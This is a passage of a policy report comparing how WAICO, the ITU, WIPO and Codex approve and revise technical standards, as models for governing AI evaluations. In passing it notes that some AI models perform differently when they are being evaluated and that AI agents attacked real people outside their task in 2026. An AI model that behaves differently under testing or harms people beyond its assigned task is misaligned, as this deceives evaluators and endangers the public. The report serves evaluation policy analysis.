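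For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies instead on a code of practice, which experts drafted in under ten months and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires evaluations to be internally sound, applicable to conditions outside the test and reproducible, but leaves much of the detail to developers and evaluators. The EU could write the code quickly partly because signing is voluntary and the drafters did not have to go through the standards committees.

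Of the three older treaty bodies in this comparison, only the ITU already writes texts on how to assess AI models. It has Recommendations on assessing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. The Doha agreements of November 2026 cover its future work on AI.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss policy. The panel presents its annual report to the Dialogue, which was to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 (潘, 2025, *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制*). The panel could review evidence from tests and explain where experts disagree about it, but neither body is responsible for building or maintaining tests.

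### A new treaty organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in 2025. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Kenya. Eight more signed at the end of the month, including Iran and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

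The agreement creates a Council, where member states make decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can also set up subsidiary bodies. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law, lists WAICO's functions under the agreement. They include aligning and coordinating "AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards", building skills, matching suppliers of AI with users and encouraging open-source development. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI, which could complicate tests of hacking ability, because they interest armies and spy agencies as much as companies.

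WAICO's mandate to align technical standards would allow it to work on evaluation standards but does not require it to. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists three priorities for WAICO in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026): building up members' AI capacity, matching supply with demand and supporting the UN's work. Testing is not among them.

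The Council can make decisions only when at least two-thirds of all members are present. It must first seek consensus. If that fails "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 29 members, at least 20 must attend. If only 20 attend and none abstain, a proposal needs 14 votes to pass. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, which is slightly too low because two-thirds of 20 is 13.3.

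| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

The table assumes that nobody abstains. Under the usual meaning of "present and voting", abstentions do not count, so fewer votes can be enough. If 20 of 29 members attended and 8 abstained, 8 of the remaining 12 could adopt a text. The first row matters because the agreement enters into force after only three states have ratified it. One vote could then be enough for a decision, as Magliveras warns, but only if the other member present abstains. He is right more broadly that a very small group could take WAICO's first decisions, including adopting its rules of procedure.

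At full attendance, 13 of 38 members could block a proposal. SESEC notes that most members have limited AI capabilities, so states without frontier developers could in principle outvote or block China on a technical text. They might also depend on Chinese experts to explain it. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will be pluralistic or will in practice adopt standards led by China.

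The Council's schedule could be a bigger problem for AI tests than its voting rule. The Council makes decisions at plenary sessions, and it holds one annually. If it met only once a year, a test finished just after a session would wait nearly twelve months for approval, and test content with a useful life of nine months would be out of date before it took effect. The Council could avoid this by letting a subsidiary body approve new content, if members were willing to delegate that power.

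WAICO's members will pay annual contributions, but it may also accept money from companies and individuals and earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, and they may not distort WAICO's purposes. An AI developer could therefore help pay for the body that evaluated its models, unless the Council adopted a stricter funding rule for testing.

By late 2026, WAICO had no testing record to judge. On 6 November, China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement establishing the organisation, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said that China was the first state to ratify and that work to set up the organisation was continuing, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). So the agreement still needed two more ratifications when China voted.

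China is not in the Network, and the US has not signed the WAICO agreement. Kenya is the only Network member among the first 37 signatories of the agreement. It contributed tasks and tools to the Network's third joint exercise, and translated and checked material in its own language. It could bring that experience to WAICO in Shanghai. It could easily share published methods such as the *Best Practice* guide, but sharing unpublished tests would require the consent of the governments that own them.

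## How fast can the ITU approve and revise a technical standard?

The ITU typically approves a technical standard about two months after a committee agrees that the draft is ready. In the 1980s approval could take four years. Two months is quick enough even for AI test content that stays useful for only nine months. It takes longer to write the draft, approve texts that affect regulation, or change a recently approved text.

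### Study groups and written contributions

Each study group in the ITU's standards branch covers a field such as security or signalling (the messages networks exchange to set up calls and connections). Governments, companies and universities submit written proposals for new text or changes, and an editor incorporates those the group accepts into a draft. In May 2023 the branch had 268 Sector Members, mostly companies, 223 Associates and 172 academic members (ITU, 2023).

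ITU staff don't write the standards, so a topic stalls if no member sends contributions. In its plan for 2026, the ITU (2025) rated this risk as medium in likelihood and high in impact. Overall output is still large, with members approving 381 new and revised Recommendations and related texts between July 2024 and May 2025.

Study Group 11, which is responsible for signalling and test specifications, met in Geneva for nine days in July 2026. The ITU's *Executive Summary of SG11 meeting* (2026) reports that the group sent 17 drafts to the fast approval procedure and two to the slow one, and started 29 new pieces of work, including a framework for AI testing. The group will not meet again until March 2027, so a draft that just missed the July meeting could wait almost eight months, unless one of the group's working parties met sooner. That wait would use up most of a nine-month useful life.

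### The traditional and the fast procedure

Texts with policy or regulatory implications, such as telephone numbering plans, normally go through the traditional approval process. Under ITU rules (2024), a study group first "determines" that a draft is mature. The director of the branch's staff then sends every member a summary and an invitation, which must arrive at least three months before the deciding meeting. Member states, but not companies, reply on whether the group may consider the text. It may if at least 70% of the replies are in favour, or if nobody replies. At the meeting, any member state can block approval. A delegation with doubts can abstain, record a reservation or ask for four more weeks.

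Most other texts go through the alternative approval process, which the ITU introduced in 2001. The ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023) sets out the steps:

1. A study group or working party gives its "consent", meaning it agrees that the draft is ready.
2. The staff post the draft online for a four-week "last call". If no member state or Sector Member comments on anything but typing errors, the ITU treats the text as approved.
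3. If there are comments, experts revise the draft and the staff post it again for three weeks. It passes if nobody comments this time.
4. If comments continue, the draft goes to a study group meeting. Members try to reach unopposed agreement, but if they fail, the text still passes unless two or more of the member states present oppose it.

Last call takes four weeks, compiling the comments takes about two, and further review takes three. That adds up to about nine weeks, not counting the time spent resolving the comments.

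A member state at that final meeting can also declare that the text has policy or regulatory implications, which stops the approval and can move the text to the traditional process. AI reporting rules would probably qualify for the fast procedure. A threshold that decided whether a company could release its model would clearly have regulatory implications, so a single government could block its approval this way. Test protocols might qualify, depending on whether any law referred to them.

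### How long approval takes

In *ITU-T accelerates standards process* (2002), William Gardner, an engineer who took part in the ITU's work on optical networks, compared approval times before and after the change. The table combines his figures with more recent ITU averages.

| Period | Typical approval time |
|---|---|
| Until 1988 | Up to four years |
| 1989–1993 | Two years |
| 1993–1996 | 18 months |
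| 1996–2000 | Nine months |
| 2001, fast procedure | Under 8 weeks for 59% of texts, under 12 weeks for 78% |
| More recent, fast procedure | About nine weeks |
| More recent, traditional procedure | About nine months |

Until 1988, members approved standards only at an assembly held every four years, so a draft finished early in the cycle had to wait for the next assembly. Printing and distribution usually took another year, according to Lightwave's *Changes in ITU document approval*. According to the ITU, approval time had fallen to nine months by 2000, roughly the gap between study group meetings at the time. The fast procedure removed that wait by letting members approve texts online between meetings.

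The ITU's *Standards approval* says the fast procedure cut approval time by 80 to 90%, and compares today's two months with four years in the mid-1990s. That comparison overstates the procedure's effect, because the older figures include publication and earlier reforms had already saved much of the time. By Gardner's figures, the fast procedure cut approval from nine months to about two, or nearly 80%.

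The time taken by the traditional procedure varies a good deal. The ITU (2026) told members that a text on secure computing at the edge of a network went out for consultation on 1 December 2025 and passed in March 2026. For E.164, the standard for international telephone numbers, a study group determined the revised draft on 14 February 2025 and members approved it a year later, on 13 February 2026, according to the ITU. It was published on 30 April, according to CADE's *ITU updates global telephone numbering standard to reflect evolving services*.

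The procedure can also end without an approved standard. On 1 April the ITU (2026) asked governments whether Study Group 11 could consider a proposed global registry of mobile phone identity numbers, which would help countries detect counterfeit phones. On 27 July the ITU (2026) announced that the text had not passed because support was below 70%, so the group never voted on the registry itself.

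### The two-year rule, and drafting

After approving a text, members should normally wait at least two years before seeking to change the same passages. This guideline applies to both procedures and is meant to give equipment makers a stable standard to build to. It exempts corrections of significant errors and amendments that add to the earlier agreement without changing it.

For AI tests, this could be a bigger obstacle than approval time. The table below shows the share of time a standard would be informative if it were revised every 24 months, calculated with the formula and the approximate useful lives estimated earlier.

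| Part of the standard | Useful life | Fast approval (2 months) | Traditional approval (9 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | 60 months | 100% | 100% |
| Test protocol | 12 months | 42% | 13% |
| Test content | 9 months | 29% | 0% |

An AI body could benefit from the exception for additions. Adding a harder simulated network to a list of tests, while keeping the old one, might count as a complement to the earlier agreement. Raising a fixed token budget would be harder to present as a complement.

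None of these figures includes drafting time. A long drafting period does no harm unless the group has to settle the tasks well before it gives consent, for example because engineers need months to build and check a network before anyone can run a model on it.

### Video compression and the networks of the 1980s

The ITU has kept up well in video compression, which reduces the data needed to store or send video. It writes these standards jointly with ISO and the IEC. Members approved H.264 in 2003, H.265 in 2013 and H.266 in 2020, and each needs roughly half the data of the one before for similar picture quality. The committee called for proposals for H.266 in October 2017, and members approved the standard less than three years later.

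The experts settle many of their arguments by measurement. They put a proposed technique into shared software, run it on an agreed set of video clips, and keep it if it saves enough data to justify the extra computing. The standards specify only how a device decodes a video, so companies can keep improving their encoders, the software that compresses the video, without waiting for a new edition. This is partly why H.264 is still widely used more than twenty years after its approval.

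H.265's technical success did not guarantee its adoption. Companies that used it had to negotiate with several groups of patent holders, and the cost and uncertainty helped persuade Google, Netflix and others to form an alliance in 2015. The alliance released a royalty-free rival, AV1, in 2018.

The ITU did much worse with computer networks. In the late 1970s ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of standards meant to let computers from any manufacturer communicate, and the ITU's standards committee joined in. The two organisations published a common seven-layer model of networking in 1984, but the detailed standards took years more. ARPANET, the American research network that grew into the internet, had already switched to the TCP/IP protocols on 1 January 1983, and universities soon got a working version with their Unix computers. The US government required its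 agencies to buy OSI-compatible products from 1990, then dropped the requirement in 1995 because TCP/IP had become dominant.

The four-year approval cycle didn't help, but faster approval alone would probably not have saved OSI. Telephone companies and computer makers disagreed about how a network should carry data, and the committees kept both approaches as options, so two products could follow the standards and still fail to connect. The committees also wrote much of the design before anyone had tried it at scale, while internet engineers expected working software before they advanced a standard. Some of the OSI work survived. The certificates browsers use to check a website's identity follow X.509, an ITU standard from 1988.

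The video experts had working software, an agreed measure of improvement, and participants who intended to use the result. OSI was short of all three, and it had a free competitor that people were already using. Testers can try out AI tests before approving them, as they can with video compression, but they lack an agreed measure of improvement. Anyone can see which of two video files is smaller, but experts can reasonably disagree about which of two hacking tests better predicts real harm.

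### How the ITU judged 5G

The ITU's radio branch runs a process much closer to an AI evaluation. For each generation of mobile technology, it publishes minimum requirements, invites candidates, has outside groups test them, and decides which to include in the global standard. The 4G round drew six candidates. Thirteen evaluation groups reported on them between October 2009 and June 2010, according to the ITU (2010).

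In the 5G round, which the ITU calls IMT-2020, one ITU report set the minimum performance, a second explained how to test it, and a third contained the templates for submissions. The requirements included a peak download speed of 20 gigabits per second and capacity for a million connected devices per square kilometre. The test report described five environments, including an indoor hotspot, a dense city and a rural area, in enough detail for different groups to simulate the same conditions. Evaluators checked some requirements by simulation, some by calculation and some by reading the candidate's specification.

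Work on the test method was due to run from February 2016 to June 2017, in the ITU's *Anticipated Time Schedule*. The ITU's *Completion of Step 4 of the IMT-2020 process* (2020) dates the first invitation to candidates and evaluators to 22 March 2016. The rest of the ITU timetable was as follows:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Candidates submit their technologies |
| February 2020 | Outside groups submit their evaluations |
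| June 2020 | The working party decides on the main characteristics |
| November 2020 | The working party completes the detailed standard |

*Preparing the ground for IMT-2020* (Romano, 2017) reports that nine evaluation groups had registered by October 2017, when 250 delegates met for a workshop on the process. Seven candidates eventually reached the final decision. Two came from 3GPP, the partnership of regional standards organisations that writes most mobile phone specifications. China, South Korea, the Indian standards body TSDSI and the Chinese company Nufront submitted one each. The European standards body ETSI and the DECT Forum, an industry group for cordless technology, jointly submitted the other.

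The ITU accepted five of the seven submissions. The Chinese and Korean submissions drew on 3GPP's technology, so the ITU's outcome report (2020) specified only three technologies, two from 3GPP and one from TSDSI. The ITU's member states still had to approve the choice, as Mobile Europe noted, and they did so in February 2021.

The working party made an exception for the other two candidates and sent them back to the evaluation stage with additional material rather than rejecting them outright, while the accepted technologies went ahead on schedule. Fourteen groups registered to evaluate them again, and the ITU lists reports from eight. The ETSI and DECT Forum technology then passed and joined the standard in an early 2022 revision, which did not include Nufront's. The ITU acknowledged a new submission from Nufront in February 2024, and evaluators were still reporting on it a year later.

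The evaluation groups were "independent" only in a fairly loose sense. ETSI's evaluation group reported on ETSI's own candidate, and groups from China and South Korea took part although their countries had submitted technologies. The published method offers some protection, because a group that produced an implausible result would have to explain why others could not reproduce it.

### Where 6G stands

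The ITU is still approving the requirements for the 6G round, IMT-2030. Its working party already had a working draft, *Minimum requirements related to technical performance for IMT-2030 radio interface(s)* (2024), in February 2024. The working party agreed on the requirements two years later, and its parent study group was due to approve them formally in December 2026, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *IMT-2030 (“6G”) Minimum Technology Performance Requirements for Radio Interface Technologies* (2026). The test method and the submission rules are again in separate reports, which the working party was drafting alongside the requirements in 2025, according to the same blog's *ITU-R WP 5D reports on* (2025).

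Companies and industry groups can submit candidates for 6G from early 2027, and the ITU aims to have final standards by 2030, according to TelecomTV's *Defining 6G Networks*. The ten months between agreement on the requirements and their expected approval in 2026 count as an adoption delay here. That delay matters little for requirements that will guide a decade of engineering, but it is longer than some AI test content stays useful.

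### What would work for AI tests

The ITU separates its minimum requirements, test guidelines and submission templates. An AI body could do the same with its thresholds, test protocols and reporting rules, so that members could revise a protocol without reopening the argument about the threshold. Having several outside groups test the same candidate would also help, because comparing their results can expose faults in method, as it did in the Network's first joint exercise.

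Publishing the tests themselves would be much riskier. Tuning a radio system for the ITU's simulated city usually makes it work better in real cities, but training an AI model on known tasks can invalidate the test. Some AI models also perform differently when they are being evaluated, whereas a radio system does not, apart from the usual gap between a simulation and a real network.

The incentives also differ. Companies want the ITU's approval because it helps them sell equipment and gain access to frequencies that governments have set aside for mobile networks. They therefore have a strong reason to demonstrate their best performance, and evaluators mainly have to check for exaggeration. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer usually prefers a low score. Evaluators would have to raise the score themselves through larger budgets, better tools and repeated attempts, and they would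 need the developer's cooperation.

Operators in South Korea and the United States launched 5G services in April 2019, before the ITU's decision and three months before its deadline for candidates. The late decision did little harm, because the ITU was judging whether the technology was good enough, not whether it was safe to release. After the July deadline, outside groups had seven months to evaluate the candidates. By November 2026, four months after GPT-5.6 Sol's release, two newer OpenAI models had overtaken it. Evaluators given the same seven months would still have been testing the older model.

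## How does WIPO keep its classifications and technical rules current?

WIPO's members revise the international patent classification every year with little difficulty. But they took almost twelve years to replace a file format for gene sequences, even though the drafters had settled the text after three years. Treaties are even harder to update, and one that members adopted in 1989 never took effect.

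### The patent classification

Patent examiners have to search earlier patents from many countries to check whether an invention is new. The International Patent Classification (IPC) sorts those patents by technical field so that examiners know where to look, whatever language the patents are in. It is a hierarchy of sections, classes, subclasses and groups. A patent on a neural network, for example, goes in section G (physics), class G06 (computing), subclass G06N (computing based on specific models) and group G06N 3. WIPO administers the IPC under the Strasbourg Agreement of 1971.

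A change to the International Patent Classification (IPC) starts with a request from a patent office. One office acts as rapporteur, collecting comments in an online forum and redrafting the proposal. The IPC Revision Working Group, which meets twice a year, then prepares the change and a Committee of Experts approves it, a division of work described in WIPO (2005). The Committee can normally decide by simple majority, but it needs a three-quarters majority if a fifth of the countries voting think the change would alter the classification's basic structure or force offices to reclassify many patents.

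The five largest patent offices (those of the United States, Europe, China, Japan and South Korea) discuss some proposals among themselves before other members receive them. According to WIPO's *Report* (2026) on the Committee's February meeting, Germany asked for read-only access to the five offices' forum. The Committee agreed that other members should at least get a summary of the earlier discussion when a proposal reaches them.

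New editions of the International Patent Classification (IPC) used to come out about every five years. A reform that took effect in 2006 split it into a core level and an advanced level. The core level had about 20,000 groups and a three-year revision cycle, and the advanced level started with about 70,000 subgroups, according to Makarov's *Basic Facts About IPC Reform*. The plan was to revise the advanced level every three months, according to Mondaq's *IPC Reform*. Members gave up the two levels within a few years and settled on a single edition each January.

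According to its *International Patent Classification* news page, WIPO publishes each edition on 1 July and it takes effect the following January, which gives offices six months to update their databases. The Working Group reported on its spring 2026 session in early June, so text agreed there takes effect about seven months later. Text agreed the previous autumn was too late for the January 2026 edition, so it takes about thirteen months to come into effect.

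New technologies often get their own categories late. Machine learning got its own group in January 2019. Convolutional and generative networks got theirs in January 2023, although convolutional networks had dominated image recognition since 2012. The delay did little harm because examiners could still find these patents under the broader heading for neural networks, though they had more patents to read.

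Semiconductors needed a bigger change because the old structure had no room left for them. An expert group led by the European Patent Office (EPO) designed a new class, H10, and the Committee closed the project in February 2026 after what it called an exceptionally long effort. At the same meeting, it approved a catalogue of emerging technologies with 11 top-level categories. The catalogue is not binding, so WIPO's staff can update it twice a year or more often, and offices can use it to decide which parts of the classification to revise next. Some members had worried that there were no objective criteria for what counts as "emerging".

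Reclassifying old patents is the least successful part of the upkeep. When the Committee splits a category, patent offices have to move the existing documents into the new ones, and they have fallen far behind. The Committee decided to clear the backlog from the 2009 to 2016 editions by automatically moving the remaining documents, some of them seventeen years overdue for reclassification, to preset categories starting in August 2026. WIPO has tested AI for this work, but only to inform the offices, and the Committee wants people to remain central to classification.

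### A finer classification beside it

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) and the EPO wanted more detail than the IPC offered. The EPO already used a finer version of the IPC, while the USPTO had its own system. In October 2010 the two offices announced that they would explore a joint system to make searching more effective (USPTO and EPO, 2010), and they launched the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC) in January 2013.

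The CPC had some 250,000 symbols at its launch, according to Managing IP's *EPO and USPTO unveil new classification system*. Powell and Morey (2012), in *Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC)*, counted about 375 subdivisions for business methods, against 50 in the IPC. The EPO and USPTO search huge collections and benefit from small categories. A small office with few patents benefits much less but would still have to learn them, so a scheme for all offices tends to have broader categories. The CPC has still spread well beyond its founders. IPWatchdog's *USPTO and EPO Announce Launch of Cooperative Patent Classification System* (2013) forecast that more than 45 offices and 20,000 examiners would use it.

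The CPC stays aligned with the IPC mainly because it adds digits to IPC symbols. Held and Kim (2013), in *Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC)*, give the example of the IPC group H01L 21/285, which contains finer CPC groups such as H01L 21/28512. The offices also maintain a list that matches each CPC symbol to an IPC symbol. They update the CPC on the same day that a new IPC edition takes effect in January. When they make a large change to the CPC, they may also propose it for the IPC.

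Members of an AI treaty could similarly all agree on broad kinds of test, while a smaller group with strong testing institutes maintained the detailed tests within each kind. The Network's members could be that group. But governments with competing AI companies may want different things from a test, unlike American and European examiners, who want the same thing from a classification.

### Twelve years for a file format

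Patent applications in biotechnology often include long lists of DNA or protein sequences. From 1998, applicants had to use a format called ST.25 for these lists. In a request that WIPO (2010) passed on to members, the EPO complained that scientists did not use this format anywhere else and that it was easy to make mistakes in it. The operators of the public gene databases found the patent data so unreliable that they discarded applicants' annotations and generated their own.

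The EPO proposed a replacement in XML, a text format with labelled fields that software can check automatically. It asked for the work to begin on 17 September 2010 and hoped that members would adopt the new standard, ST.26, in 2011. Patent offices around the world made its use mandatory on 1 July 2022, more than eleven years after the EPO's request.

| Period | Stage | Months |
|---|---|---|
| September 2010 – September 2013 | Offices draft the standard and consult the public | 36 |
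| September 2013 – May 2014 | The text waits for the standards committee to meet | 8 |
| May 2014 – March 2016 | The committee cannot agree on its agenda | 22 |
| March 2016 – January 2022 | WIPO and the offices prepare for the switch | 69 |
| January – July 2022 | Postponement | 6 |

The 22-month delay from May 2014 was caused by a dispute over development policy, not gene sequences. In 2007 WIPO's members had adopted a Development Agenda, meant to give more weight to the needs of poorer countries. Egypt, speaking for a group of developing countries, wanted the standards committee to discuss its contribution to that agenda. Members could not agree on this, so the committee adjourned without formally opening its business, according to WIPO's *Summary by the Chair* (2014). The developed countries did not want the committee to have to report on development at all, according to Third World Network,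 an advocacy group for developing countries. The committee had already adopted ST.26 informally, the EPO reported, but the formal decision had to wait until it reconvened in March 2016.

Adoption took about 30 months from the final draft in September 2013. It would have taken eight months if the committee had agreed on its agenda.

The longest stage was planned. In 2017 members chose 1 January 2022 as the single date for the switch, so that no applicant would have to file the same invention in two formats. WIPO's staff supplied one program that helps applicants prepare a sequence list and another that lets patent offices check it. WIPO told its General Assembly in 2017 that it would release the applicants' program in 2019. Development took about four years, and the staff released the fourth stable version a week before the switch, according to WIPO (2022).

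The postponement resulted from a delay in a different part of the organisation. Member states had to amend the rules of the Patent Cooperation Treaty before ST.26 could become mandatory for international applications. Covid-19 shortened their 2020 meeting, so they could not vote on the amendments until October 2021, as WIPO (2021) explained to patent offices. Some offices said they couldn't change their own rules and computer systems with less than three months left. All 29 offices that replied supported a six-month delay, including some that were ready for the original date.

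Revising the new format is going faster than replacing the old one did. In November 2025 the committee approved version 2.0, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, about 20 months later, according to WIPO's *Summary by the Chair* (2025). National law adds work even for small revisions. After WIPO's members approved version 1.7 in December 2023, the USPTO had to issue a separate rule to add it to US regulations. The committee can also fail to agree on routine subjects. At the same 2025 meeting, it did not reach consensus on a standard for cleaning up names in patent data.

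### Treaties, and the rules underneath them

States adopted a treaty to protect integrated circuits, or computer chips, in Washington in 1989. The United States and Japan, which made most of the world's chips, voted against it. The treaty needed five ratifications and got three, so it never entered into force, though a 1994 trade agreement included most of its provisions.

WIPO did better with its two "internet treaties", one on copyright online and the other on performers and record producers. Delegates finished both at a three-week conference in December 1996, after about five years of preparatory talks. Each treaty then needed 30 ratifications. The copyright treaty entered into force in March 2002 and the other in May, more than five years after the conference. AI reporting rules that stay useful for five years would have gone out of date while they waited for ratification.

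The Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), signed in 1970, avoids this problem for most of its detail. It lets an inventor file one international application and decide later in which countries to seek a patent. Its rules have three layers:

- The treaty itself sets out the basic system and the powers of each body. Member states normally need a special conference to revise it.
- The Regulations cover matters such as deadlines, fees and the contents of an application. The PCT Assembly, where all members sit, can amend them by three-quarters of the votes cast, although in practice it works by consensus. A few rules require unanimity.
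- The Administrative Instructions contain finer detail, including the format for sequence lists. WIPO's director general can change them after consulting the patent offices concerned.

An amendment to the Regulations binds members from the date the Assembly sets, without ratification. The Assembly often lets a country delay applying an amendment that conflicts with its national law. In 2026 it approved changes that require an email address and telephone number for each application and protect some personal data, effective 1 July 2027, according to WIPO's *PCT Assembly Approves Modernized International Search and Examination Framework for Users*. But Ritti (2026) reported in *Competing visions for WIPO reemerge at General Assembly* that the head of the USPTO singled out proposals to amend the PCT as a key American concern in July 2026.

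An AI treaty could copy these layers. Members might put the organisation's purpose and powers in the treaty, thresholds in the regulations, and protocols and report templates in instructions that the staff could change. The hard part would be persuading governments to put anything important in the instructions, because far more depends on an AI test than on the format of a gene sequence.

### Who pays

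WIPO earned 976.4 million Swiss francs in 2024 and 2025, 95% of it from fees (WIPO, 2026). PCT applicants provided 76%, and users of the international trademark system another 17%. Member states contributed 36.5 million francs, or less than 4%. A government therefore cannot do much damage by withholding its dues, and WIPO can pay for work such as the sequence software from its own earnings.

The money depends on inventors continuing to file. They filed 6.9% fewer international patent applications in those two years than WIPO had forecast, although fee income came in almost exactly on budget. Ukraine's patent office, UANIPIO, reports that WIPO expects total income to fall to 945 million francs in 2026–27. WIPO's reserves of 884.3 million francs are slightly more than it spent in the previous two years, so it could absorb a modest fall. Over a longer period, though, the secretariat has good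 reason to keep the users who pay its fees satisfied.

That pressure would be much stronger at an AI testing body. WIPO received about 550,000 PCT applications in two years, averaging roughly 1,350 francs each, so few applicants individually matter much to its income. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models. If five of them paid equal fees, each would provide a fifth of the budget and could threaten to leave. The fees would also have to be compulsory, because an inventor gets something useful from a PCT application, while a developer mostly gets the risk of a bad result from testing.

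### Which parts of an AI standard are like a classification

The closest match to the IPC is a shared list of dangers and the kinds of tests used to detect them. Members can add headings as new dangers appear without invalidating the existing ones. When AISI's agents attacked real people outside their task in 2026, a staff-run catalogue like WIPO's list of emerging technologies could have included that behaviour within weeks, long before members agreed on how to test for it.

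Reporting rules are more like ST.26. A secretariat could publish the report template that the Network still lacks, along with a free program that checks whether a report states the model version, the budget and the number of attempts. It would not need six years of preparation for a common start date, because readers can cope with two report formats for a while.

Shared software would help with protocols too, because common scoring code would prevent the differences in answer extraction that skewed scores in the Network's first joint exercise. Programmers could also update the code between members' meetings. It would not settle harder questions, such as how much time and money to spend on bringing out a model's abilities.

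Test content fits this model badly. If test tasks followed the IPC's calendar, with a seven-month wait and one edition a year, tasks with a useful life of nine months would be informative for only two months of each year. Tasks agreed at the autumn session would be out of date before they took effect. Thirty-eight member states attended the Committee of Experts in February 2026, and circulating secret tasks to that many delegations would make a leak likely. Testers would also face an equivalent of the backlog of old patents, because comparing results across editions would require running each new test on older models, some of which the developers may have withdrawn.

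The chip treaty is a better comparison for AI thresholds than the patent classification is. The countries with the most chipmakers stayed out, which left the treaty with little to regulate. The United States and China could likewise stay out of an agreement on AI thresholds, with the same result.

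## How does Codex turn new science into agreed safety limits?

Codex routinely sets safety limits. In 2025 its pesticide committee approved about 200 new residue limits in one session, according to National Law Review's *Main Outcome of the 56th Committee Session on Residues of Pesticides* (2025). An uncontroversial limit can go from the scientists' recommendation to adoption in under two years, but a contested one can take eight years. Even the shorter time is too long for AI test content, though it might be short enough for a threshold that describes an ability.

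### Scientists assess the risk and governments decide what to allow

Codex separates risk assessment from risk management. Independent experts assess risk by estimating how much of a substance people can safely consume and how much they are likely to consume. They work in committees that the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) run separately from Codex. Member states manage risk by deciding which limit to adopt, both in Codex's own committees and in the Commission.

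Despite its name, the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) also assesses veterinary drug residues for Codex. Its experts serve as individuals, not as delegates, though some work for governments. According to JECFA's *Summary and Conclusions* (2015), an official of the US Food and Drug Administration chaired the November 2015 meeting, and a professor from Imperial College London was vice-chair.

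Members who doubt the science can send JECFA's experts a "concern form", as they did over lasalocid, a drug against parasites in poultry. JECFA considered whether a single exposure could disturb the gut bacteria that keep out harmful microbes, decided this was not a concern, and left its recommended limits unchanged.

The experts can also decline to recommend a limit, as JECFA did for two of the five drugs it evaluated at the 2015 meeting. Diflubenzuron, an insecticide, can break down into a substance that causes cancer, and JECFA had too little information on how much of it people would consume. Sisapronil had no long-term toxicity study. An AI testing body would also need to be able to withhold a verdict. Otherwise it would sometimes have to guess, especially if testers keep getting less time with models before release.

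The same division could work for AI. Testing institutes would estimate what a successful attack on Zero Energy implies for real company networks, and states would decide how much of that risk to accept. This would help people see whether a disagreement was about the evidence or about what to do. It would not keep politics out, since members can postpone or reject a limit that the experts consider safe. The division also needs some protection. In 2002, some forty years after Codex began, an independent evaluation recommended separating risk management from risk assessment, according to a Codex Alimentarius Commission list of its recommendations.

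### From a dog study to a limit for beef liver

Ivermectin kills parasites in livestock, and traces of it remain in the meat. JECFA re-evaluated the drug in November 2015, and its reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. **Find a dose that does no observed harm.** In a 14-week study, dogs that received 0.5 mg per kilogram of body weight a day showed no ill effects. The harms that JECFA was looking for were dilated pupils and slower weight gain.
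2. **Divide by a safety factor.** JECFA used 50, which is 5 × 10. The 5 allows for differences between dogs and people. The usual value is 10, but JECFA had studies of how both species process the drug. The other 10 allows for some people being more sensitive than others.
3. **Calculate the acceptable daily intake.** This is the amount a person could consume every day for life without appreciable risk. Dividing 0.5 mg by 50 gives 0.01 mg, or 10 micrograms (µg), per kilogram of body weight. For a person weighing 60 kg, that is 600 µg a day.
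4. **Estimate what people will consume.** JECFA expected 38 µg a day, about 6% of the acceptable intake. A second method of estimating diets gave 9% for the general population and 15% for children.
5. **Propose limits.** For cattle, JECFA recommended 800 µg per kilogram of liver, 400 for fat, 100 for kidney and 30 for muscle.

The recommended limits are lower than safety alone would require because they reflect the residues that remain when farmers and vets use the drug properly. JECFA checks that those residues are safe. A sample over the limit therefore suggests that the drug was misused, but the food may still be safe.

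If someone ate JECFA's standard daily portions (300 g of muscle, 100 g of liver, 50 g each of kidney and fat, and 1.5 litres of milk), all containing residue at the limit, they would consume about 129 µg of the compound that laboratories measure, or about a fifth of the acceptable intake. Their total residue intake would be somewhat higher, because laboratories measure only one component of the residue.

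JECFA also set a limit for exposure on a single day. Healthy volunteers had taken 1.5 mg per kilogram, the highest dose in the study, without harm. JECFA divided that dose by 10 to allow for differences between people, then rounded the result from 0.15 to 0.2 mg per kilogram. Residues are highest at the injection site, and a child who ate meat from there could reach 41% of the limit.

The acceptable daily intake had been much lower until the early 1990s, when new human data led JECFA to cut its safety factor from 500 to 100, according to EMA, the EU's medicines regulator.

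| Evaluation | Dose without observed harm (µg/kg a day) | Safety factor | Acceptable daily intake (µg/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new human data | 100, in mice | 500 | 0.2 |
| Early 1990s | 100, in mice | 100 | 1 |
| 2015 | 500, in dogs | 50 | 10 |

Researchers had meanwhile found that many mice of the strain used in the older studies lack a protein that keeps ivermectin out of the brain, so they were a poor guide to the drug's effects on people. JECFA had started with a cautious limit and relaxed it as the evidence improved. An AI body could also start with a cautious threshold, but it should not expect to relax it in the same way, because new evidence often shows that frontier models can do more than testers thought.

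### The eight steps to adoption

After the experts recommend a limit, it goes through much the same procedure as other Codex texts. Codex Alimentarius' *How does Codex elaborate standards?* describes eight steps with two rounds of comments.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The Commission approves the new work |
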